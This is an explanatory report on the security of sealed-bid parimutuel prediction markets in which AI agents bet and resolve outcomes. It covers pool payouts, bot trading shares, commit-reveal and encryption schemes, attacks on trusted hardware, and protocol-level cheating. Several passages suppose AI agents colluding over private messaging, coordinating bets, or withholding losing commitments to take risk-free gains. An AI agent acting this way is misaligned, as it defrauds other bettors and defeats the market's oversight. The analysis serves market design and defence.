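# Safety of automated trading agents in prediction markets: manipulation, collusion and the limits of cryptographic guarantees

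## What is a sealed-bid parimutuel market, and what do AI agents do in it?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as who wins an election, whether a central bank cuts its rate, or whether bitcoin is above some price at noon. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), a Yes contract priced at 40 cents therefore implies a 40% chance. Traders want to make a profit, while people who never place a bet use the prices as forecasts. An attacker may therefore want either to take money from the market or to control its forecast.

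Much of the trading in prediction markets is now automatic, and some of it is done by AI trading agents. These are programs built on a learned model, typically a language model, that choose and place bets without a person approving each one. Developers have begun to build markets with such agents in mind. One design they have tried is the sealed-bid parimutuel market, in which every bet stays hidden until betting closes and the winners then share the whole pool.

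### Order books and pools

The large prediction markets use an order book, which is a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader who thinks Yes is worth more than 60 cents can accept an offer to sell at 60, or post an offer to buy at 58 and wait. In a trade at 60, the seller in effect pays 40 cents for No, and the two payments make up the dollar that the winner collects. The buyer knows when buying what a win will pay, and can resell the contract before the event if the price moves. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of markets that run on blockchains (shared public ledgers), distinguishes prediction markets from bookmaking by this ability to resell. All Yes contracts in a market are identical and can be resold by anyone who holds them, whereas a bookmaker's bet is tied to one customer and that customer's odds.

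A parimutuel pool works differently. All stakes go into one pot, and those who backed the winning outcome divide it in proportion to what each of them staked on it. Bayraktar and Munk (2016), in *High-Roller Impact*, trace the scheme to horse racing in the late 1800s; worldwide, racing pools took in about 75 billion euros in 2014. If T is the whole pool and W the total on the winning side, a winning stake s receives

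s × T / W

and a losing stake receives nothing. Organisers normally keep a percentage of the pool, which the examples here ignore.

Suppose the pool holds $500 on Yes and $500 on No. The implied probability of Yes is the share of the pool bet on Yes, in this case 50%, and each dollar bet on the winning side would pay $2. Another bettor now puts $100 on Yes. The pool grows to $1,100, with $600 on Yes, so the implied probability rises to 600/1,100, or 54.5%, and a Yes outcome would pay 1,100/600, or $1.83 per dollar. The new bettor would collect $183.33, for a profit of $83.33. The earlier Yes bettors would also receive $1.83 per dollar instead of $2, while a No outcome would now pay the No bettors $2.20 per dollar.

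The payout per dollar is one divided by the implied probability, which is why the split of the pool can serve as a forecast. A bettor's own stake therefore worsens the odds they get, because it raises the implied probability of the outcome they backed. If the $100 is the last bet to arrive, it makes money on average only if Yes is more than 54.5% likely, even though the implied probability was 50% just before the bet.

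A pool has some advantages for a small automated market. Bettors don't have to find a partner for each trade, and the pool cannot run short because it pays out exactly what it took in. However, nobody knows what a bet will pay until the last stake is in, and bettors usually cannot sell their bets early. The formula also fails if nobody backed the winning side, since W is then zero, so the rules must cover that case separately, for instance with refunds.

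### Why designers hide the bets

On a public blockchain, anyone can see which account bet what, and when. Developers of sealed markets mainly object that this lets traders copy others' bets or trade ahead of them. wizicer's *Anonymous Prediction Market*, a prototype that encrypts bets, gives both as reasons for hiding them. Adeyemi and Akintunde's *ShadowMarket*, another prototype, adds that large traders avoid open markets because a visible position reveals their reasoning.

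The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* offers some evidence of copying. It reports that high-volume traders and automated accounts on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market, follow the bets of likely insiders on military questions. In a pool, copying reduces the original bettor's winnings. If an imitator sees the $100 bet above and adds another $100 on Yes, the pool grows to $1,200, with $700 on Yes. The payout falls to $1.71 per dollar, and the original bettor's profit drops from $83.33 to $71.43.

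Trading ahead is mostly a problem in order books, where a fast program can see a large purchase coming, buy first, and sell at the higher price the purchase creates. A pool has no resale and pays every winning dollar the same amount, so betting a second earlier gains nothing. In an open pool, the advantage comes from betting late, when the bettor can see everyone else's stakes and nobody has time to react to the new bet. Bayraktar and Munk cite theoretical work by Ottaviani and Sørensen that gives conditions under which all informed bettors wait until the final moment.

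Visible odds can also cause herding. Bettors who see 54.5% on the screen may take it as evidence and move their own estimates towards it, so that the pool partly counts the same opinion several times. Hiding the odds prevents this, but agents that run on the same model and read the same news may still make the same mistake independently.

However, if the market hides the totals as well as the individual bets, nobody can get a forecast from it until betting is over, when the forecast may be of little use. Bettors also cannot tell how much they could win. Someone with $100 to put on Yes does not know whether a win will pay $1.83 per dollar or $1.20.

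### One market from question to payment

AgentMarket is the clearest example of a market with agents in every role. It is a prototype parimutuel market that, according to its makers, needs no humans. They describe it on the *AgentMarket* page of ETHGlobal, which organises hackathons, short contests in which teams build software. The pool appears to be unsealed, since they describe running odds and don't mention hiding bets. ShadowMarket can illustrate the sealed steps instead. Both run on test networks, where the tokens have no value.

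In AgentMarket, a Creator agent writes a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and stakes tokens when it posts the question. If the question is whether it will rain in Nairobi on Friday, the rule specifies which weather station to use and how many millimetres count as rain.

Betting then opens. AgentMarket's Bettor agents research the outcome and stake tokens on one side. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) shows more clearly what such an agent does from minute to minute. It replayed four real markets from Kalshi, a US exchange with an order book. Every five minutes of market time, a language model received a short text with its cash, its holdings, the best current prices and the time left. The model could look up more detail, place or cancel orders, or do nothing. The model tested, gpt-4.1-nano, lost $110.62 of its $4,000, while a program that bet at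 random lost $5.13, mainly because the program traded much less. A test of one small, old model on four markets tells us little about how well current agents forecast, but the same loop applies to them.

The sums an agent needs are different in a pool. It must estimate the probability of rain and also the final size of each side, because its own stake shifts the odds. Consider an agent that puts Yes at 60%, cares only about average profit, and bets last into the $500/$500 pool. Its expected profit from a stake x is

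0.6 × 500x / (500 + x) − 0.4x

where the first term is 60% of the profit on a win and the second is 40% of the stake it would lose. This peaks at a stake of about $112, which leaves the implied probability at 55%. The agent stops well short of its own estimate because each further dollar spoils the odds on the dollars before it. In a fully sealed pool it cannot even do this calculation properly, since it has to guess the two $500 figures.

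The software stops accepting bets at the deadline. Until then, ShadowMarket receives only a cryptographic fingerprint of each bet, which hides both the side and the amount. After the deadline, bettors reveal the figures behind their fingerprints and pay in the money, so an agent has to return and act a second time. T, W and the odds do not exist until this step.

Settlement is the step that declares the winning outcome. The software cannot observe the outcome itself, so it depends on an oracle, which is a data feed, a voting body or a model that reports what happened. AgentMarket uses a vote among Resolver agents, each of which researches the question and tries to give the answer it expects the others to give. Every vote includes a fingerprint of the agent's research report and a certificate, produced by special hardware, identifying the language model that ran the analysis. ShadowMarket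 instead puts the question to commercial language models.

The program that holds the pool then applies the formula and releases the money. If it rained, the $100 bettor collects $183.33.

Two features of AgentMarket could enable abuse. The agents exchange market signals and voting intentions over a private messaging system, which they could just as easily use to arrange bets. Also, unless the rules prevent it, one person could run the agent that writes the question, several that bet on it, and some of those that decide the answer.

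### How much of this exists

Prediction markets overall are now very large. *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (The Block, 2026) puts the two leaders' trading above $50 billion for that month. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) gives about $142 billion for Kalshi alone in the third quarter, roughly $68 billion of it in parlays, which pay only if several predictions all come true. Both venues match buyers with sellers, as do most of their smaller blockchain rivals. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) lists Opinion, Predict and Limitless alongside Polymarket as order-book venues.

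Sealed pools have nothing comparable. The published designs are mostly hackathon prototypes, and the claims about them come from their own makers. ShadowMarket is a sealed pool, but its description refers only to users in general and gives AI a role only in settlement. Obimbo's *PrivAgent Markets* lets outside AI agents bet on their own on a test network, and Obimbo promises that bets stay fully private. But the privacy technology Obimbo lists protects the calls to the language models that decide the outcome, and it is unclear how it would hide a bet. Devfolio's *Fhe-Pred* (2025), also a prototype, encrypts individual bets but keeps the market itself public.

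The nearest thing to a live pool for agents is a listing on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-on skills for AI agents. The listing advertises a parimutuel market with bets in real USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. The market's odds are public, and ClawHub has flagged the skill for review. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes another market, Delphi, as built for agents and settled by an AI judge, a language model that reads the evidence and declares the outcome. No system in this group clearly combines hidden bets, a shared pool, agents that bet and real money. Evidence about how agents behave therefore has to come from other kinds of market, and it may not apply to this one.

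### How much of the trading is automatic

AI agents trade on the big order-book venues. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes one, Polystrat, which trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. The available figures do not measure how many such agents there are.

The most careful count is *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. It covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets (accounts) from September 2025 to August 2026. Bitquery classed a wallet as machine-run if, in any month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of wallets met this test, but they made 63% of the trades and moved 28% of the money. An earlier Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, *Most prediction market traders are losing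 money while bots rack up gains*, used a looser rule of 50 trades on an average active day or 1,000 in total. Bots then made up 5% of wallets and 75% of volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The periods differ, but much of the gap between 28% and 75% must come from the definitions, because the looser rule can count people as bots if they make three trades a day for about a year.

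Neither rule can distinguish a language model from a ten-line script. The Bitquery test probably also misses the agents that matter most here, because an agent that reads for an hour before placing two bets a day would pass for a person. Bitquery attributed 55% of the money to machines in markets within 15 minutes of settling, but 16% in markets with more than a week left, which suggests that it mostly caught programs that compete on speed. Outsiders cannot run the same test on Kalshi because its trade data have no user identifiers. Kalshi had 80.5% of one week's volume in September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). There is therefore no reliable public figure for the share of trading done by AI agents.

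Bots' profits on Polymarket are also a poor guide to what agents would earn in a sealed pool. Silverman and colleagues report research in which bots did well because they got in earlier and at better prices, although ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, likewise finds that successful traders post offers and wait for others to accept them. A sealed pool offers neither advantage, since every dollar staked on the winning outcome receives the same payout, no matter when it was staked. To do well there, an agent would have to forecast better, make better guesses about what others had staked, or cheat.

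### Where an attacker can strike

The bets are the most obvious target for manipulation and collusion. An agent can bet to move the implied probability rather than to profit from odds it believes are wrong, or several agents can agree on what each will bet.

Other attacks target the protocol, meaning the software and cryptography that process the bets. Someone who can read a sealed bid early, or stop a rival's bet from being opened in time, has an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill.

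Traders may also be able to influence the event they are betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether the price of a cryptocurrency goes up or down over as little as five minutes. By March 2026, daily trading in these contracts was about $30–40 million. A trader who holds Up on bitcoin has a reason to buy bitcoin just before the deadline to push up the price.

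Settlement can also go wrong, even when the bets are honest and nobody has interfered with the event. If the oracle makes a mistake or somebody corrupts it, the market pays the wrong people. In the example market, if the true result is No but the oracle declares Yes, the formula pays all $1,100 to the bettors who were wrong.

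## What do the cryptographic tools guarantee?

A sealed pool has to hide each bet until the deadline and stop the bettor from changing it afterwards. The simplest method, which ShadowMarket uses, is commit-reveal. Bettors publish a fingerprint of each bet, called a commitment, and reveal the bet after the deadline. Other designs encrypt the bets, compute on them in encrypted form, or process them inside protected hardware. Each of these guarantees depends on an assumption, for instance that the people holding the keys won't conspire.

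### Commit-reveal, step by step

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) specifies a commit-reveal protocol for a forecasting contest between AI agents. The agents submit probabilities for questions taken from Polymarket, without staking money, and a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) scores their forecasts. The contracts are live on the Polygon blockchain, but the scores published so far come from a simulation. The same commit-reveal steps would work for bets.

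Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions. For each question the agent writes its probability as a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so 60% becomes 6,000. It also draws a random 32-byte secret, usually called a salt. It then puts the round number, the list of forecasts and the salt through a hash function H, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits:

c = H(round number, forecasts, salt)

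The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different one. The only known way to recover the input from the hash is to guess inputs and hash them. The agent sends c to the contract before the commit deadline.

After the deadline, the agent sends the forecasts and the salt. The contract hashes them again and accepts the forecasts only if the result matches the stored c. An agent that loses its salt before this step therefore cannot open its commitment, even if it still has every forecast. Once the time for revealing has ended, anyone can call the contract to fetch the outcomes and calculate the scores.

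A good commitment has two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means nobody can learn the message from the commitment, and binding means the sender cannot open it to a different message.

Binding depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash. An agent would need such a pair to choose between a forecast of 60% and one of 20% after committing. With a sound 256-bit hash, finding one takes about 2^128 attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need roughly ten trillion years.

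Hiding depends on the salt. Without it, an observer could hash every plausible forecast and look for a match. A round with one question would have only 10,001 possible inputs, which a laptop could try in well under a second. Seven questions allow about 10^28 combinations, too many to try, but the observer can try the likely ones first. If the agent forecasts in whole percentages and stays within five points of the Polymarket price, there are 11 possibilities per question and about 19.5 million in total, which is easy to search. A bet would be even easier to guess, because two sides and any whole-dollar stake up to $10,000 give only 20,000 possibilities.

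Each of these guesses must be tried with 2^256 possible salts, which makes the search hopeless. The salt must be unpredictable, and the agent must use a new one each time because each reveal makes the salt public. An AI agent should take the salt from the computer's random-number generator, because a language model that writes a random-looking string itself may produce one that somebody can guess.

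Commit-reveal doesn't hide which account committed or when. The hash doesn't show that the bettor has any money, and the scheme cannot force anyone to reveal or prevent one agent from copying another's commitment. It hides the bet only from people who see nothing but the hash. *SoK: Privacy-Preserving Order Matching* (Arote, Saiz and Kiffer, 2026), a survey of 22 private trading systems, lists three that use commitments or encryption but still let an operator or relayer read the orders in full.

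### The alternatives compared

Most of the alternatives don't require the bettor to come back and reveal the bet. Some can also keep individual bets private after betting closes, or check facts that a hash doesn't establish. The table shows what each tool would do in a betting pool.

| Tool | Guarantee | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-reveal | Nobody can read a bet from its hash, and the bettor cannot change it | The hash function is sound and the salt is random | Observers guess bets early, or bettors change them |
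| Threshold encryption | Nobody can read a bet until enough key holders cooperate | Too few holders collude, and enough turn up at the close | Colluders read bets early, or the bets stay locked |
| Time-lock encryption | Nobody can read a bet until a long calculation finishes | Nobody can calculate much faster than the designer expected | The owner of a faster machine reads bets early |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Software can add up the bets without decrypting them | Key holders don't collude, and the machines compute honestly | Colluders read every bet, or the totals are wrong |
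| Multi-party computation | Several servers calculate the totals, and none of them sees a bet | Fewer than a set number of servers collude | Colluders read bets and, in some designs, falsify totals |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A hidden bet or a calculation obeys the stated rules | The proof system is sound and the code states the right rules | Unfunded bets or false totals pass the check |
| Trusted hardware | The machine's operator cannot read the bets or alter the program | The chip, its keys and the site are all secure | The operator reads bets or forges the chip's certificate |

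### Encrypting bets until the deadline

Threshold encryption splits a decryption key among several holders, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. wizicer's prototype pool uses it. Before betting opens, a committee jointly creates a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a bet. Each member receives a share of the matching private key, which nobody holds in full at this stage.

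The bettor encrypts the side of the bet and posts it with a proof that the bet is valid. The prototype draws a new random number for each encryption, because otherwise anyone could encrypt "Yes" with the public key and see whether the result matched. After betting closes, enough members combine their shares to rebuild the private key and decrypt the bets. They post the total for each side so that the contract can work out the payouts.

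The bettor doesn't have to return for any of this, which suits an agent that may crash or run out of funds in the meantime. The prototype hides only which side the bet is on. The bettor's address and the amount are public. In the pool from the previous section, anyone could see a $100 bet and a total of $1,100, but not that $600 of the total was on Yes and $500 on No.

Committee members who collude can find out the split between Yes and No bets early, which is worth money. Suppose the public total is $1,000 and an agent thinks Yes is 60% likely. If only $300 is on Yes, a final $100 bet on Yes makes an average profit of $65. If $700 is on Yes, the same bet loses $17.50 on average. An agent that learns the split from the colluding members can bet in the first case and stay out in the second, while an agent that doesn't know the split has to risk the loss to have a chance of the profit.

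Requiring more committee members to decrypt makes it harder to read bets early but easier to block their opening. In a committee of ten where seven must cooperate, seven colluders can read the bets early, and four can keep them locked by refusing to take part. The rules therefore need a remedy for bets that nobody opens. Chainlink's *BanhMiCast* describes a test-network market with an emergency refund if a batch of bets fails to settle. The market's nodes decrypt bets in batches while trading continues, so each bet stays hidden only briefly. This prevents others from trading ahead of the bet, but they can still react to the price after the batch settles.

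Time-lock encryption doesn't need a committee because it makes decryption slow instead. In the classic version, the bettor hides the decryption key behind a calculation that has to run one step at a time. Starting from a number x, the solver squares it again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

x → x² → x⁴ → … → x^(2^t) (mod N)

The bettor chose N by multiplying two secret primes, and knowing the primes gives a shortcut to the answer. Everyone else has to do all t squarings in order, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. Anyone can eventually open the bet, even if the bettor has disappeared.

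Setting t is difficult. If a puzzle takes an ordinary computer one hour, an attacker with a chip ten times as fast can read the bet after six minutes. To protect a one-hour betting period against that attacker, the puzzle must take an ordinary computer ten hours. Everyone then waits ten hours for the result unless somebody with fast hardware agrees to open the bets. Some services sold as time-lock encryption avoid this by having a committee publish a key at a fixed time, but this is a form of threshold encryption, so the committee could still collude. None of the prototype pools described so far appears to use a time lock.

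### Computing on encrypted bets

In wizicer's design, the committee ends up seeing every bet. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can avoid this, because it lets software add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the final result gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers.

A pool could record each bet as a stake s and a side b, where b is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. For every new bet, the contract would update two encrypted totals:

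Yes total: add s × b

No total: add s × (1 − b)

At the close, the key holders would decrypt only the two totals. A $100 bet on Yes would have added $100 to the Yes total and nothing to the other, but nobody would need to decrypt the bet itself.

The payout can still reveal the bet. If the contract publicly pays an account $183.33 from the $1,100 pool, anyone can calculate that the account staked $100 on Yes. Arote and colleagues found similar leaks in the trading systems they surveyed. Developers describe how trades settle for 12 of the 22 systems, and eight of those 12 make settlement information public. Only one of the 22, which uses dummy orders, explicitly hides the fact that somebody has placed an order. The survey relies on developers' untested claims, so the systems may leak more than it reports. It cites a separate analysis of one system, Renegade, which found that some of the system's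 privacy claims didn't hold.

Encrypted totals also allow a new kind of fraud. A bettor could secretly set b to 5 instead of 0 or 1. A $100 bet would then add $500 to the Yes total and take $400 off the No total, and nobody could see why. Each bet therefore needs a proof that b is either 0 or 1. *SoK: Fully-homomorphic encryption in smart contracts* (Aronoff, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Zama, a company that makes FHE software for blockchains, handles such proofs. A small group of operators takes about 1.5 seconds to check each proof away from the blockchain, then signs a statement that the encrypted input is valid. The blockchain's own computers then have to trust the signature.

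FHE also needs someone to hold the decryption key. When Aronoff and colleagues examined the systems from Zama and a competitor, Sunscreen, both companies described sharing the key among many holders but had implemented only a single holder. A newer Zama framework does split the key. It is designed for about 13 reputable operators, and secrecy holds as long as fewer than a third of them collude, which means at most four if there are 13.

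It is unclear what would stop a fifth from joining. Aronoff and colleagues point out that these systems have no way to punish key holders who collude, such as taking a deposit from them. A deposit would probably help less against early reading than against other misconduct, because colluders can decrypt a copy of the bets on their own computers without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Punishing them would depend on one of them confessing or on suspiciously good bets.

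FHE is also slow. In tests on a 2021 laptop, comparing about 100 pairs of encrypted numbers took around 25 seconds. Aronoff and colleagues concluded that FHE could not yet run at scale directly on a public blockchain such as Ethereum. A pool should need less computing time than an order book, because it mainly needs additions, which are faster than comparisons. Zama does the heavy calculation on separate machines, so users must again trust these machines, because enough corrupt ones could tamper with the results.

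At least one large sale has now been run on encrypted data. Zama sold some of its own tokens in a sealed-bid auction from 21 to 24 January 2026. According to Zama's *$118M committed for the first encrypted ICO on Ethereum* (2026), bidders chose a public price and a private amount, and the software calculated the clearing price, which is the lowest price at which a bid was filled, directly from the encrypted amounts. The Defiant's *Zama’s Encrypted Ethereum Token Auction Draws $118M in Commitments* (2026) gives the company's figures of 11,103 bidders, $118.5 million committed and a sale price of $0.05 per token.

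The auction is good evidence that computation on encrypted bids can handle thousands of participants and large sums, but weaker evidence that the bids stayed secret. Zama says that nobody, including Zama itself, could see the amounts, but outsiders would have seen the same successful sale even if key holders had read them. Some bids also came through the trading platforms KuCoin and CoinList, which presumably knew what their own customers had bid. Zama added these bids to the auction contract only at settlement. The auction also needed no oracle, because no outside event determined who won.

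Multi-party computation spreads the work among several servers instead of computing on one encrypted copy. In a simple version, a bettor splits a $100 stake into three random-looking numbers that add up to 100, such as 417, 952 and −1,269, and sends one to each of three servers. A real system does this arithmetic within a fixed range so that each number on its own reveals nothing about the stake. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the bettors, and the servers then add their three sums together to get the total of all the stakes.

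All three servers would have to collude to read a bet in this version, but any one of them could halt the calculation or spoil the total. More elaborate versions tolerate some missing or dishonest servers, but they also let a smaller group of colluders read the bets. Arote and colleagues note that a sealed-bid auction was one of the method's first practical uses, and 14 of their 22 trading systems rely on it. In most of those 14, privacy holds only if the number of colluding participants stays within a limit, as with threshold encryption.

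### Proving that the rules were followed

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, it can supply the missing check that b is 0 or 1 without revealing which.

wizicer's pool uses two such proofs. Each bettor proves that the bet is valid and that there is money behind it, without revealing the side. After the close, the committee proves that the totals it has posted match the bets it has decrypted. Without the second proof, a dishonest or faulty committee could post any totals it liked. Suppose it posted $300 for Yes instead of the true $600, in a pool of $1,100, and Yes won. The formula would promise winners $3.67 per dollar, or $2,200 altogether, which is twice what the pool holds.

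Whoever makes a proof must know the private information, so these proofs don't hide the bets from the committee. Designers therefore usually combine the proofs with encryption or commitments.

A proof also guarantees only the rule as the code states it. If the developers forget to require that b is 0 or 1, a bet with b set to 5 will pass every check. Many of the more compact proof systems begin with a setup procedure that creates a secret, which the people running the setup must then destroy. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs that look valid. Because the proofs reveal so little, people might not notice the forgery until the pool ran out of money.

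### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware instead decrypts the bets, but only inside a protected part of a processor. The chip encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. It also issues a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program it has loaded. Bettors can check the attestation and encrypt their bets so that only that program can decrypt them. The program stores the bets and releases the totals after the deadline. It can use ordinary code, so it runs much faster than FHE.

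Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, its built-in software and whoever has physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the protection in AMD's server chips, states these conditions and adds that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. If the program has a bug that pays the wrong side, the attestation will still be valid.

Recent attacks have undermined trust in physical security. In the poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between the processor and memory of current Intel and AMD servers and observed the encrypted traffic. They built the equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation signing keys from Intel machines that passed as fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can run an unprotected program and still produce a certificate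 that it is protected.

They also tested the attack on real blockchain systems. On BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, a dishonest operator could trade ahead of users without detection. On Secret, a network for private smart contracts, they obtained a master key shared by all validators, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network. A sealed pool that encrypted its bets with one shared key would have the same weakness.

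AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix because the product's security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise treats them as out of scope. That position may be reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, since the provider guards the building and has little reason to attack its customers. It is much less reassuring in a blockchain network that anyone can join, where the person running the machine may also have money in the pool.

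*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires new hardware, because current chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time. It also notes that, in the meantime, machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check that a machine is in such a data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Users of those projects must then trust the data centre as well as the chip maker.

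Guards don't help against every attack, however. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Milan is an older line, so the result doesn't show that current chips have the same flaw, but it does mean that a sealed pool shouldn't rely on physical security alone. For a pool with large stakes, trusted hardware looks safer as an extra layer on top of encryption with several independent key holders, so that a broken chip would not be enough to expose the bets.

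### What the checks cover

A well-designed pool can use these tools to establish three facts about a bet. A commitment recorded on the blockchain shows that the bettor fixed the bet before the deadline. A deposit, or a zero-knowledge proof about the bettor's funds, shows that money backed it. Public code or another proof can show that the pool calculated the payout as specified. A pool may offer only some of these guarantees. Foresight Arena's hashes, for instance, prove nothing about funds because the contest doesn't involve stakes.

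The payout check does not test whether the declared outcome is correct, so a pool that pays the wrong side after an oracle error still passes. In wizicer's pool, an oracle supplies the winning side. Foresight Arena reads the results recorded for Polymarket's markets, and if those results are wrong, its scores will be wrong even though the contract calculates them correctly.

The tools also don't show how many people are behind the accounts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov limit each agent to one commitment and one reveal per round through the service that submits them, and present this as protection against one person posing as many. But any blockchain address can register as an agent, and creating addresses costs practically nothing, so one person can still act through many accounts. In a pool, splitting $100 among ten accounts doesn't increase the payout, but it makes one large bettor look like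 ten small ones.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also say that commit-reveal keeps the forecasts independent, because agents cannot see each other's predictions before submitting their own. But commit-reveal only prevents agents from learning each other's predictions from the contract. Two agents can still agree on a forecast in a private chat, follow instructions from the same owner, or reach the same answer because they run on the same model. If both commit to 60% with different salts, their hashes will look unrelated and pass every check.

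## How can an agent cheat when every cryptographic check passes?

The checks in a commit-reveal market apply only to bets that bettors open. A bettor who regrets a bet can leave it closed, and the contract can never test the hash it holds. If bettors lose no money by leaving bets closed, an agent can make contradictory bets and open only the one that wins.

### Withholding the losing bet

ShadowMarket appears to allow this kind of cheating. Its bettors pay only when they reveal their bets, and Adeyemi and Akintunde mention no deposit at the commit stage. Bettors therefore pay after the deadline, when the result may already be public even though the software has not declared it.

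Suppose other bettors have paid in $500 on Yes and $500 on No in a market on whether it will rain on Friday. An agent has posted two hashes, one for $100 on Yes and one for $100 on No. It rains before the agent has to pay, so the agent opens the Yes bet, pays in $100 and never opens the No bet. The pool now holds $1,100, with $600 on Yes, and the agent receives $183.33, a risk-free gain of $83.33. If the day had stayed dry, it would have gained the same amount by opening only the No bet. Both hashes were valid and on time, and the contract calculated the payout correctly.

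The gain comes from the other Yes bettors, who would have shared $1,000 and now share $916.67.

Honest bettors face the same temptation, because anyone who bet on No can save the whole stake by not paying once it has rained. In the example, Yes bettors can profit only because $500 of No money came in before the result was clear. If everyone waits, only the Yes bettors pay, and each gets back what they put in. A pool that collects money in this order may therefore fail because no losing bettors pay, even if nobody sets out to cheat.

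Closing the reveal period before the event helps, but an agent can still wait for the others to reveal and then look at the odds. Suppose an agent thinks Yes has a 60% chance, commits $100 to each side, and reveals last. If the others have bet $300 on Yes and $700 on No, the agent reveals only its Yes bet. If they have bet $700 on Yes and $300 on No, it reveals only its No bet and makes $10 on average, whereas it would lose money on average if it had to honour its Yes bet. The agent can also use news that breaks between the commitment and reveal deadlines to choose which bet to reveal.

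### Deposits and locked stakes

In *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains*, Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues (2026) call the missing property "no free bid withdrawal". They argue that an auction cannot combine this property with hidden bids and free participation. If entry costs nothing, a bidder can look at the other bids and then decide whether to open its own. So bettors must put some money at risk when they commit.

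The table applies five possible rules to the agent above. Other bettors still have $500 on each side, so the agent's profit is the same whichever side wins.

| Rule for an unopened bet | Profit with $100 committed to each side | Profit with $1,000 committed to each side |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $83.33 | $333.33 |
| Stake locked at commitment, then refunded | $83.33 | $333.33 |
| $83.33 deposit forfeited to an outsider | $0 | $250.00 |
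| $83.33 deposit forfeited to the winners | $13.89 | $305.56 |
| Stake locked at commitment, then paid into the pool | $0 | $0 |

A deposit of $83.33 stops the $100 agent only because it happens to equal that agent's gain. If the agent opens a winning stake s, the others have W on the winning side and the losing side has L, the gain is

s × L / (W + s)

In a sealed pool, the organiser doesn't know L or W when setting the deposit, and may not know s. With $500 on each side, the gain approaches $500 as the stake grows. A flat deposit would therefore have to be about $500 to deter everyone, and even someone who wanted to bet $5 would have to put it down.

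It also matters who receives the forfeited money. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) considers an auctioneer who commits many fake bids and opens only the ones that suit it. The paper proposes a fine for each unopened bid, paid to the winning bidder. In a pool, the cheating agent is one of the winners, so it gets part of its fine back. In the table, it recovers a sixth of the fine in the $100 case and two thirds in the $1,000 case.

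Locking the full stake removes the gain from withholding a bet of any size. The unopened $100 on No stays in the pool as a losing bet, so the pool holds $1,200, with $600 on Yes. Winning bets pay $2 per dollar, so the agent gets back the $200 it put in, the same as if it had opened both bets. If the pool were uneven, the agent could win or lose money, but only as much as an honest bettor who had made the same two bets.

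This idea is not new. Vyper's *Blind Auction*, an example contract in the documentation for a smart-contract language, refunds the money sent with a bid only if the bidder reveals the bid correctly. The contract must also ensure that the money arrives early enough. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Zhu describes an auction in which each bidder puts collateral into a separate blockchain address, and warns that the money must be there before anyone reveals a bid. Otherwise, a bidder could wait until most bids were open before deciding whether to fund its own, as in ShadowMarket.

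However, locked stakes also punish accidents. An agent that crashes or loses its salt forfeits its $100 even if it was right about the rain. Forced opening is one way to avoid this. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) gives the example of Riggs, an auction protocol that uses a form of time lock so that others can open a bid if the bidder doesn't. Somebody then has to do the long calculation, and *Sealed-bid Auctions on Blockchain with Timed Commitment Outsourcing* (2024) points out that Riggs doesn't settle who should bear the cost. Forced opening alone also wouldn't protect a pool like ShadowMarket, since it would reveal the losing bet without collecting the $100 behind it.

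### Revealing after the verdict

Chainlink's *mask-prediction* describes a prototype in which bettors lock their stake when they submit the hash. After the deadline, an AI judge declares the outcome, and then the bettors reveal their bets. Anyone who bet on the wrong side forfeits the stake. The two-hash trick fails here because the agent has already put up money for both bets.

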